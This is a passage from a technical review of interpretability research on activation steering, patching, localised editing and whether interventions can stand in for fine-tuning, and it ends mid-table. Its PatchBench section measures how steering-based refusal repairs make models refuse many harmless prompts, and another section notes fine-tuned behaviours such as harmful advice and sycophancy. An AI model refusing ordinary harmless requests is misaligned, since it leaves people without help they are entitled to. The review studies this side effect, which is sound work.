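On Qwen3-8B, they compared steering with a method that shifts the action scores at the output and leaves the internal activations unchanged. Steering had a net gain of 38, and the output shift had a net gain of 35. Steering changed the chosen action in 52 errors, but in 14 of them the new action was also wrong. For the output shift, the counts were 58 and 21. Steering therefore corrected a larger share of the errors it changed (73 against 64 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.189).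 The similar net gains matter more for the question of mechanism, because the output shift corrected nearly as many errors while bypassing whatever computation produced the decision.

Li and Li use the word "repair" only when an intervention meets ten conditions, which include limits on damage and requirements for confidence intervals. Of the three models in the table of random directions, only Qwen3-8B met them all. The other two had scores whose confidence intervals included zero. Steering broke no correct decisions in Qwen3-8B, but the router had selected only six. With no failures in six trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is

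$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

Showing that the rate was below 5 per cent would have required at least 59 such decisions without a failure. The official conditions measure damage as a share of all correct decisions, so passing them does not establish that steering is safe for the decisions it affects. The positive result also covers only one kind of error on one benchmark.

### Damage close to the repair

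Developers also use steering to make a model refuse harmful requests that it previously answered. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested whether these repairs affect only their target. They call the methods activation patching, although all are forms of steering.

They started with 27,870 prompts from public collections, reduced them to 15,314, and ran them on eight open models. After automatic filtering and a manual check, they kept 50 confirmed failures for each model. The set of failures differs by model because a prompt that a model already refuses leaves nothing to repair.

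For each failure, a language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen make the same harmful request in other words, with altered spelling or punctuation, or in another language. Five have the same structure as the original but a harmless purpose, and five use its key words in a harmless question. Two scores measure the share of harmful prompts, including the original, that the repaired model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse.

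They tested four steering methods. AST adds a refusal vector to every prompt, while CAST adds it only when the activations match a condition. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength according to a measure of harmfulness, and AlphaSteer learns limits intended to protect ordinary use. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The figures below are percentages for two of the four main models.

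| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful refused | Harmless not refused | MMLU | Mistral-7B: harmful refused | Harmless not refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 | 32.2 | 99.2 | 62.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 73.2 | 95.8 | 51.7 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 77.2 | 96.0 | 50.2 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 89.9 | 63.2 | 40.4 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 91.4 | 60.8 |

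Every method made the models refuse far more of the harmful prompts, including reworded ones, but often more of the harmless prompts too. With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 26.3 points. This is probably because knowledge questions rarely meet CAST's condition for steering, whereas prompts that resemble the original failure often do. AST increased refusals of harmless prompts the most in every model; Gemma-3-4b refused 71.6 per cent of them, up from 1.2 per cent before the repair.

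AlphaSteer and AdaSteer had the opposite effect, lowering Mistral-7B's MMLU score by more than ten points but leaving its treatment of the harmless neighbours almost unchanged. A test close to the repair and a general test can therefore each miss damage that the other detects.

The scores rely on an automatic classifier to recognise refusals. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6 per cent of 202 responses, and its error rate is too low to explain the larger differences. The results also depend on how the researchers tuned each method, so they are better evidence that the damage occurs than of a permanent ranking of the methods.

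The two groups of harmless prompts help identify what triggers a refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer caused few refusals of harmless questions that reused the key words, but many refusals of harmless requests with the same structure as the original. In Gemma-3-4b, Canesse and colleagues found that CAST caused more refusals of the prompts that reused the key words than of those that kept the structure. A method that responded only to harmfulness would cause neither kind of error.

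## Is the place that patches well the right place to train or edit?

Steering works only while someone applies it, so a permanent repair requires changing the weights. An obvious plan is to use patching to find the components responsible for a behaviour, then edit or train only those components. This assumes that the best weights to change are in the same place as the activations that carry the behaviour.

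### Locating a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on single facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the MLP outputs from the clean run at one token in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is how much this restoration raises the probability of the right answer. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

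"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. It then replaced each fact with a false one at each of nine layers, using ROME, which makes a rank-one edit to the output matrix of one MLP block. If a fact is easiest to overwrite where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

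ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested harder problems, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and other methods, including fine-tuning one or five layers. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left much unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, a set-up that is almost identical to causal tracing and has little practical use.

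Hase and colleagues think that tracing shows where information about a fact is present during an ordinary run, while an edit only needs a place from which it can override that information. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, one edited layer may outweigh several others. They sum up this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers usually does great damage.

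The tracing results may also have been misleading. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in such results nearly disappeared when they replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of correlation when they set activations to zero, but that doesn't test replacement with a similar subject either, so a better localisation method might have predicted editing success better.

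Successful edits are also weak evidence about storage, because a rank-one edit can make a block supply an answer it never held before. Researchers often check that they have found the right component by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but this check adds little if many other components would also pass it. Tracing did help with the coarser choice of which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

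### Patching from a fine-tuned model into its base

Causal tracing compares two inputs in one model. Comparing two models on the same input is a more direct way to find out what training changed. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching for this purpose. The method runs a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompt and copies chosen activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model.

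The task was to keep track of objects in seven boxes. The prompt lists where each object is, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Llama-7B did this correctly 66 per cent of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82 per cent, even though that training did not involve boxes.

The researchers first found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then ran the same 72 heads on their own in the fine-tuned models, with the other heads mean-ablated:

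| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1 per cent or less. In the circuit, some heads detect the right object's position in the list, others pass this position to the last token, and a final group, the value fetchers, attends to that position and copies the object. Swaps between prompts with different boxes and objects confirmed these roles in all four models.

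Copying the outputs of the value fetchers from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the outputs of the heads that transmit the position also raised accuracy substantially. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved a mechanism that already existed.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is good, but patching the value fetchers reveals little about which step improved. Their output contains the object itself, so copying it from a better model supplies nearly the finished answer, including the effects of every improvement made earlier in the network. Patching the position heads is more informative because they carry an intermediate result. Fine-tuning also did more than strengthen the original 72 heads. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly included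 those 72. None of this shows which weights would have been best to train.

### Where a change is stored and where it takes effect

Suppose an early neuron detects a request for capital letters, and a later attention head moves its signal to the last token. Fine-tuning changes only the neuron's weights, which raises its signal from 0 to 1. Copying the head's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model produces the signal there, so the head looks important. Copying the head's weights does nothing, because training never changed them and the head still receives a 0. Copying the neuron's weights does produce the signal, and only this test shows where training changed the model.

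Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, applied this test to instruction following in Llama models. They needed a measure that works for long answers, so they computed a steering vector for each instruction and measured how similar the model's state at a chosen layer was to it. If $F$ is this similarity, the score of component $c$ is the average of

$$\frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s fine-tuned weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{fine-tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

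In Llama-3.2-3B, cross-model activation patching for the instruction to answer in capital letters mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers. The two sets overlapped little. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues interpret the neurons as likely places where the capability is stored, and the heads as places that gather the signal and pass it on.

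To check this, they traced back from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that feed into them. Across six instructions, the overlap between these neurons and the ones found by weight patching averaged 35 per cent, and reached 54 per cent for the best-matching head. This supports a link between the two lists, though much of each falls outside the overlap.

For attention heads, the method copies only the query and output weights, because several heads may share keys and values, so it could underestimate what training changed. It also tests components one at a time and could miss changes that only work together. The researchers tested only the six instructions for which they could extract a reliable steering vector. Still, when they used the method's scores to decide how to combine several fine-tuned models into one, this approach had the best average performance of the methods they compared.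 This is some evidence that finding stored changes helps with operations on weights, at least when those changes already exist.

The position of a token matters as well as the layer. While a transformer writes an answer, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which attention reads from. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped this cache between base models and their LoRA fine-tuned versions. If the base model shows the new behaviour when it reads the fine-tuned model's cache, training must have changed how the model processes the preceding text. They tested 12 behaviours in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

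| Behaviour | Does the fine-tuned cache produce it in the base model? | Does the base cache remove it from the fine-tuned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, refusing, writing in lower case, harmful advice, sycophancy | Mostly | Mostly |
| Step-by-step reasoning in Llama | Yes | No |
| Harmful advice in Qwen, with the cache for the last prompt token left out | No | Yes |
| Extracting records, parsing commands, converting spelling to pronunciation | Mostly not | Mostly not |

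Habits and dispositions therefore depended largely on how the model had processed the prompt, while new skills depended on the weights used to generate the answer. Much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat template. These tokens were the same in every training example, so Loos and Eberle suggest that training stored the behaviour there. The pattern also varied with the training setup. Models trained with a higher learning rate, or with full fine-tuning, relied less on their own cache.

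### A bound on what local training can achieve

*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) separates three questions about a specialist, a base model fine-tuned on one subject. The localisation question is which components carry the specialist's gain. The recovery question is how much of that gain returns when a researcher patches only those components into the base model. The localised training question is whether training only the weights near those components can produce the same behaviour.

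In the ideal case, fine-tuning changes only a few components, and patching all of them reproduces the specialist exactly, because every later component is unchanged and receives the specialist's inputs. Full fine-tuning usually changes everything, so a small patch recovers only part of the gain. Scores for single components can also count the same gain twice. If one component acts only through another, patching either may restore the full gain, and patching both restores no more. Asiaee therefore uses single-component scores to rank components and measures the recovery of each set directly.

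Training is a further step because a patch supplies the specialist's activations ready-made, while a local update has to produce them with its own weights. Let $\delta_{\text{patch}}$ be the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and the specialist. Suppose that some allowed local update has outputs within an average distance $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ of the patched model's. Its expected loss $R$ then satisfies

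$$R(\text{local update}) \leq R(\text{specialist}) + L\,(\delta_{\text{patch}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}})$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality, by which the distance from the local update to the specialist is at most the distance through the patched model. The constant $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the outputs, and for ordinary next-token training it is $\sqrt{2}$ when the outputs are logits. If the gap between the specialist and the patched model is 0.1, and the gap between the patched model and the local update is 0.3, the local update's loss is at most about 0.57 higher than the specialist's. Choosing components that patch better reduces the first gap, but the second also depends on which weights the update may change and on its rank.

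The bound guarantees only that a good local update exists. Training might not find it, and limited data would add error. A large gap also doesn't imply that local training will fail, since an update could reach a low loss without imitating the patched model. Asiaee didn't measure either gap, so the experiments illustrate the distinction between the questions but don't test the bound.

### Five components that carry most of the gain

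The first experiments used small transformers in which the correct heads were known. The base model learned to classify a sequence by reading tokens at three fixed positions. The specialist had to read three other positions, and training could change only three of its 16 heads, the planted ones. In one version, random noise altered the other heads. In another, three decoy heads copied the planted ones but had almost no influence on the output. The table gives the Jaccard index between the planted heads and the three heads each method selected.

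| Method | Planted heads only | With noise | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, adding the best head each time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Largest change in activation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Looking for large changes in activation found the planted heads perfectly when there were no decoys, but patching handled the decoys better. For language models, Asiaee scored components separately, which takes less compute but did less well in this test than adding them one by one.

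The main experiments fine-tuned Pythia-410M on mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and medical research questions (PubMedQA). The candidates were 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. The score was the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer, including the end-of-sequence token that marks the end of the answer. The gain is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

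| | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's gain, in nats | 1.21 | 3.82 | 8.38 |
| Recovered by 5 components | 34% | 93% | 103% |
| Recovered by 16 components | 69% | 98% | 102% |
| Share of gain from the end-of-sequence token | 6% | 89% | 62% |
| Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | 2.0% → 3.5% | 22.7% → 23.9% | 40.4% → 54.1% |

A figure above 100 per cent means the patched model scored slightly better than the specialist. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, five components recovered 94 per cent of the gain on PubMedQA. More exact scoring of single components changed the ranking near the top, but five components still recovered 97 per cent of the gain on MMLU and 98 per cent on PubMedQA in the smaller model.

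Most of the gain on MMLU and PubMedQA came from learning to stop after a short answer, so these figures for about 1 per cent of the components are less impressive than they look. Guessing would give 25 per cent on MMLU, so neither model could do the task. On PubMedQA, the specialist answered "yes" to 99.7 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy matched that of always choosing the most common answer. About 93 per cent of its training examples had the answer "yes", compared with just over half of the test questions. Its loss on the answer token was 2.70, whereas always predicting the test set's actual answer proportions would have given a loss of 0.93.

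Asiaee therefore describes the result as a change in the likelihood of answer sequences, including their format and length. The result doesn't show where medical knowledge is located. Fine-tuning may well concentrate a simple change, such as when to stop, in a few places. The mathematics problems, where stopping accounted for only 6 per cent of the gain, needed many more components. The stopping token might explain this difference, but that is only a guess, since the tasks also differ in other ways. Still, the gains were most concentrated on the benchmarks where fine-tuning taught the model least about the subject.

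### Training adapters at equal cost

Asiaee then tested whether the patching results help decide where to train. The tests used LoRA adapters on Pythia-410M, which has 24 blocks, each containing a layer's attention heads and MLP. One method trained the blocks containing the highest-ranked heads. Three alternatives trained random blocks, the blocks whose weights had changed most in full fine-tuning, or the blocks whose activations differed most between subjects. A fifth method trained every block at a lower rank. Within each comparison, all adapters had exactly the same number of trainable parameters.

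The figures below are the loss on test answers, averaged over nine combinations of size and rank and three training runs. Lower is better.

| Blocks trained | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by patching | 1.31 | 0.727 | 1.18 |
| All, at a lower rank | 1.23 | 0.727 | 1.30 |
| Random | 1.28 | 0.730 | 1.19 |
| Largest weight change | 1.28 | 0.739 | 1.23 |
| Largest activation difference | 1.30 | 0.733 | 1.22 |

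On the mathematics problems, the blocks chosen by patching gave the worst result of the five. On the other two benchmarks they had the lowest average loss, but their lead over random blocks was smaller than the variation between training runs. Another test allowed only one to three blocks to change, which might make the choice of blocks matter more. Random blocks did very slightly better on average, but the confidence intervals included no difference.

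This isn't quite a fair test of localisation. The method chose blocks by their attention heads, although MLP blocks were among the highest-ranked components. LoRA then trained everything in the chosen blocks, including parts that patching had not selected. When Asiaee trained only the best head in each of 18 blocks on PubMedQA, with almost the same number of parameters, the average loss fell from 1.29 to 1.01. But one of the three runs showed no difference, and both kinds of adapter answered "yes" to every question. Matching the trained weights more closely to the patching ranking might therefore help, but the experiments don't show that it does.

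### Good training targets that patch badly

A representation can also be a useful guide to training even if patching it does almost nothing. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, studied questions such as "What month is four months after June?" in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier work had found that the model treats these as ordinary addition. June is 6, so it computes 6 + 4 = 10 and answers "October". It represents numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with period $T$, the number $v$ lies at

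$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T}\right)$$

For example, 3 and 13 share a position on the circle with period 10. These positions are called Fourier coordinates. In the actual model they are noisy, and accuracy fell to 36.3 per cent on questions that reached up to 95 months ahead.

The researchers trained ordinary LoRA adapters on the right answers. They trained geometric adapters without any answers, only to move the Fourier coordinates of the starting month and the number of months closer to their ideal positions at layer 18. Both kinds saw only questions whose sum was at most 24. When the researchers chose settings by their results on the full set, the best ordinary adapter reached 71.9 per cent on that set and the best geometric one 73.3 per cent. When they chose the settings on a separate range of sums, both kinds reached 62.8 per cent, so the two methods were still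 equal but the improvement was smaller.

If cleaner coordinates caused the improvement directly, copying them into the base model should reproduce it. Todd and colleagues patched the state at the last token in layer 18, with these results for the geometric adapter:

| Copied into the base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% |
| The trained Fourier coordinates | 37.3% |
| The direction in which the two models differed most | 49.2% |
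| The 16 directions in which they differed most | 68.9% |
| The 64 directions in which they differed most | 73.0% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2% |

Copying the interpretable coordinates had almost no effect, although copying 64 of the state's 4,096 dimensions restored nearly the whole improvement. To find out what the most different directions carried, the researchers replaced their values with averages over groups of prompts. Accuracy was 60.5 per cent with averages for prompts with the same sum, compared with 22.2 per cent when the prompts shared the same number of months. The directions therefore seem to carry mainly the sum, which the geometric training never targeted. A plausible explanation is that the adapter in layer 4 improved the whole calculation on the way to layer 18, so copying only the cleaned-up inputs into the base model at layer 18 leaves out the improved result.

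The layer where a researcher can read the calculation was the wrong layer to train. Adapters worked best in layers 3 to 7, with the geometric target at about layers 18 to 20. Geometric adapters in layer 17 or later brought little or no improvement. Localisation was still useful because it helped the researchers choose the training target. Accuracy fell to 28.4 per cent when they replaced the Fourier coordinates with random directions, and to 10.2 per cent when they shuffled the positions on the circles.

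A second task gave a similar result. The model had to break lines of text at a consistent width, and it represented the number of characters so far as a position on a spiral. Training that spiral towards an ideal shape reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.6. Patching only the trained spiral into the base model reduced the error to 12.9. In both tasks, a researcher who relied on patching would have rejected a good training target.

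### Mechanisms that change during training

Patching a base model can reveal only what it already does. If the task is new to the model, the mechanism that training will build doesn't exist yet. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that locating a mechanism before training is therefore a poor guide to which weights to update. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) tried instead to predict the mechanism that training would produce.

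They begin with a tiny trial run, using 1 per cent of the training data and 1 per cent of the normal learning rate. This produces a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$. They then estimate each component's importance $E$ after $K$ such steps:

$$E_{\text{later}} \approx E_{\text{now}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big] \cdot K\Delta\theta$$

Here $S$ describes how quickly the importance changes as the weights change. Suppose a component's importance is 0.10 now and is growing by 0.002 per step, and the projected rate after 100 steps is 0.004. The average rate is 0.003, so the estimated importance after 100 steps is 0.10 + 0.003 × 100 = 0.40. Since nobody knows how far training will go, the researchers average the estimates for ten values of $K$.

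They compared several methods for choosing which parts of Mistral-7B to train. One version trained only the 20 per cent of individual weights that scored highest. The other used LoRA, with higher-rank adapters for more important components. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Guide to training | Weights: logic | Weights: arithmetic | LoRA: logic | LoRA: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
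| Random choice | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Mechanism before training | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Mechanism after the trial run | 92.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Predicted later mechanism | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The predicted mechanism was the best guide to where to train, but locating the mechanism again after the trial run gave much of the benefit. The prediction mattered more for arithmetic with longer numbers or more steps, where the other guides became much less reliable. The mechanism located beforehand was a clearly better guide than a random choice on arithmetic and about as good as a random choice on logic, so these results don't support Chen and colleagues' strong claim that locating the mechanism beforehand can actively disrupt training.

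The results are harder to interpret because training every weight did worse than training a random fifth of them. All methods used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and these settings may have suited restricted updates better. The scores for language understanding tasks also differ by exactly ten points between two of the paper's tables, so the logic and arithmetic results are a safer basis for comparison.

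Prakash and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning improved an existing circuit is compatible with this work. Llama-7B could already track objects two-thirds of the time, so it had a mechanism to improve. Even then, the circuit grew from 72 heads to 175. How well the old mechanism predicts the new one probably depends on how much of the task the base model can already do. A short trial run can check this with little compute. If the ranking changes a great deal after training on 1 per cent of the data, it is unlikely to be a good guide to the rest of the training.

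## Can an intervention stand in for fine-tuning?

A short trial run helps someone choose which weights to train. Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and use an intervention to get the effect of training. Whether this succeeds depends on what the intervention has to match. Researchers can require equal task scores, where the steered and fine-tuned models get the same share of questions right; equal outputs, where both models give the same answer to every input; or equal internal changes, where the intervention puts the network into the same states as fine-tuning does.

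Equal internal changes would normally produce equal outputs, and equal outputs guarantee equal scores, but neither inference works in reverse. Two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly even if one is right and the other wrong on as many as 40 of them. Most of the evidence concerns scores, and even that is limited. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

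### Interventions that need training too

Steering vectors computed from average differences are unreliable, and most of the interventions that compete with fine-tuning are also trained by gradient descent. For example, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) trains a supervised steering vector by freezing the model's weights, adding the vector at every token, and adjusting it to make the desired responses more probable. Fine-tuning could use the same loss and examples, and would then differ only in which parameters gradient descent can change.

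Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, trains a more flexible intervention. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives its formula, which for a single direction $u$ of length 1 turns the state $h$ into

$$h + (w \cdot h + b - u \cdot h)\,u$$

This is almost the formula for subspace patching, except that patching takes the new value along $u$ from another run, while ReFT computes it from the current state with a trained vector $w$ and a trained number $b$. For a state with 4,096 entries, $u$, $w$ and $b$ together have 8,193 trainable numbers, about twice as many as a steering vector.

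Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put weight changes and steering into one equation. If a linear layer normally computes $Wh + b$, the altered layer computes

$$(W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength. Fine-tuning one layer can change both $W$ and $b$, LoRA changes only $W$, and a steering vector changes only $b$. Steering is therefore a weight update of a very restricted kind. The shared equation doesn't make the methods interchangeable, though, since a fixed vector still can't reproduce LoRA's input-dependent change.

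### A first-order comparison

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how far the two kinds of change can imitate each other in a gated MLP block, the kind that most current language models use. Two matrices read the input $h$, the block multiplies their results entry by entry ($\odot$) after passing one of them through a non-linear function $\phi$, and a third matrix writes the product back:

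$$a_g = W_g h, \qquad a_u = W_u h, \qquad m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u, \qquad \text{output} = W_d\, m$$

Suppose that steering adds a small vector $\Delta h$ to the input. Then $a_g$ changes by $W_g\Delta h$ and $a_u$ by $W_u\Delta h$. By the product rule, the output changes by about

$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big]$$

Fine-tuning leaves the input alone and makes small changes to the three matrices. The same rule gives

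$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\big] + \Delta W_d\, m$$

The bracketed terms in these first-order formulas have the same form. The last term, $\Delta W_d\,m$, has no counterpart in the steering formula because steering before the block does not change the output matrix.

For example, a block with one hidden neuron and $W_d = (1, 0)$ writes only to the first of two coordinates. When the neuron's activation $m$ is 2, the block outputs (2, 0). Steering before the block can change the 2 but never the 0. Changing $W_d$ to (1, 0.1) gives (2, 0.2), and an intervention after the block can do the same by adding (0, 0.2). But on another input with $m = 4$, the new weights add 0.4 to the second coordinate, while the fixed vector still adds 0.2. To match the weight change, the intervention has to come after the block and vary with the input.

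The two formulas differ by more than the extra term, contrary to what Adila and colleagues say. For the brackets to agree term by term, one vector $\Delta h$ would have to satisfy both $W_g\Delta h = \Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\Delta h = \Delta W_u\,h$, whereas fine-tuning can change the two right-hand sides independently. The extra term is also less of an obstacle in a real model, whose output matrix can usually write in every direction, so a complicated, input-dependent change before the block might reproduce its effect. The derivation is therefore a good reason to intervene after the block, but it doesn't prove that steering and fine-tuning are equivalent.

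Their own method intervenes later still, at the point where the MLP's output has joined the residual stream. There it can also alter what attention contributed. It turns $h$ into

$$h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

with two thin trained matrices, and does this in every layer. In their main comparisons $\phi$ simply leaves its input unchanged. A perfect intervention always exists at this point, namely the fine-tuned model's state minus the base model's state. But computing it requires running the fine-tuned model on the same input, so it can't replace that model. The practical question is whether a small adapter can predict the difference from the base model's state alone.

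### Functions that only one method can express

Adila and colleagues also show that neither method is a special case of the other. Their example is a block that computes $x + F(x)$, where $F(x) = \max(0, x)$ and everything lies on the first of two coordinates. Fine-tuning the weights that read $F$ can produce $x + \alpha F(x)$ on that coordinate. Steering after the block with a linear map can produce $\beta(x + F(x))$. The unaltered block outputs 4 for $x = 2$ and −2 for $x = -2$. Here are three functions someone might want instead:

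| Wanted | At $x = 2$ | At $x = -2$ | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x + 3F(x)$ | 8 | −2 | $\alpha = 3$ | Impossible |
| $2x + 2F(x)$ | 8 | −4 | Impossible | $\beta = 2$ |
| $2x + F(x)$ | 6 | −4 | Impossible | Impossible |

Steering multiplies both outputs by the same number, so it can't double the 4 without also doubling the −2. Fine-tuning can't change the output at −2, because $F(-2) = 0$. Together they can produce the third function. Fine-tuning first moves $F(x)$ to the empty second coordinate, which gives $(x, F(x))$. Steering then adds twice the first coordinate to the second and writes the result to the first.

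These limits apply to a block with fixed features. Ordinary fine-tuning can change $F$ too, and with one more neuron it could compute $x$ as $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$. A transformer also has many other layers that could make up for what one block lacks.

The experiments only modestly support the idea that the methods complement each other. Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and their adapter together, forcing the two to write in perpendicular directions. In nine combinations of model and task, the pair beat full fine-tuning, LoRA alone and the adapter alone in three, tied for first in two, and lost to at least one of them in four. Without the constraint, the adapter and the LoRA update learned largely the same directions in the model they examined. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that the two methods make the same internal changes, but they were trained at the same time on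 the same errors, and separately trained versions might learn different directions.

### Nearly the same accuracy

In the main result, the adapters scored on average within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning across six tasks in reasoning, mathematics and long inputs, while training about 0.04 per cent as many parameters. The table gives the average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for three of the models. The last column is for a stripped-down version that trains one fixed vector per layer, which is steering in the usual sense.

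| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Adapter after the block | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

These are good results for so few parameters, although LoRA did better on Qwen3-4B. They are weaker evidence that the adapters do what fine-tuning does. In Llama-3.2-1B, a 2.0-point loss on one task and a 1.9-point gain on another nearly cancelled out. On Winogrande, Gemma-3-1B scored 51.4 per cent after full fine-tuning and 50.8 per cent with the adapter. Guessing between the test's two possible answers would give 50 per cent, so the scores are close mainly because neither model learned the task.

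Adila and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. With the adapter, a small model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason improved from 10.2 to 84.7 per cent on the GSM8K mathematics problems, while with LoRA it reached 81.5 per cent. The starting score is suspiciously low, since another study measured 80.8 per cent for the same model on the same benchmark. Much of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format or within the length limit.

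The authors acknowledge that their theory may fail for large changes and that they mainly report accuracy and parameter counts. Neither measure shows whether the steered and fine-tuned models answer the same questions correctly, let alone whether they do so by the same computation. A high score for the adapter is also weak evidence about the base model's own mechanism, because the adapter adds trained computation to every layer and could supply a step that the base model never performed.

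### Steering towards a concept

Accuracy on questions with fixed answers is one kind of task score. AxBench tests something closer to what people usually mean by steering, which is making a model work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of four places in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

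$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which punishes imbalance. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero for any of the three gives zero overall.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the steering methods, only a one-direction version of ReFT that the authors designed was competitive with them. Sparse autoencoders did worse than even the difference of means. On the benchmark's other task, detecting whether a text contains the concept, the difference of means was among the best methods. Drechsel and Herbold found the same split between detection and control.

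Later work has changed the ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score by using labelled data to choose and name the features. The original procedure had apparently often picked the wrong feature for a concept or given the right one a poor label. But relying on labelled data also makes the method less of an alternative to supervised training.

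Xu and colleagues compared a fine-tuned weight matrix, LoRA and a steering vector on ten AxBench concepts, each at a single layer. They trained each form with ordinary fine-tuning loss and with their own objective, SPLIT, which rewards the concept and protects text quality.

| Model | Objective | Weight matrix | LoRA | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
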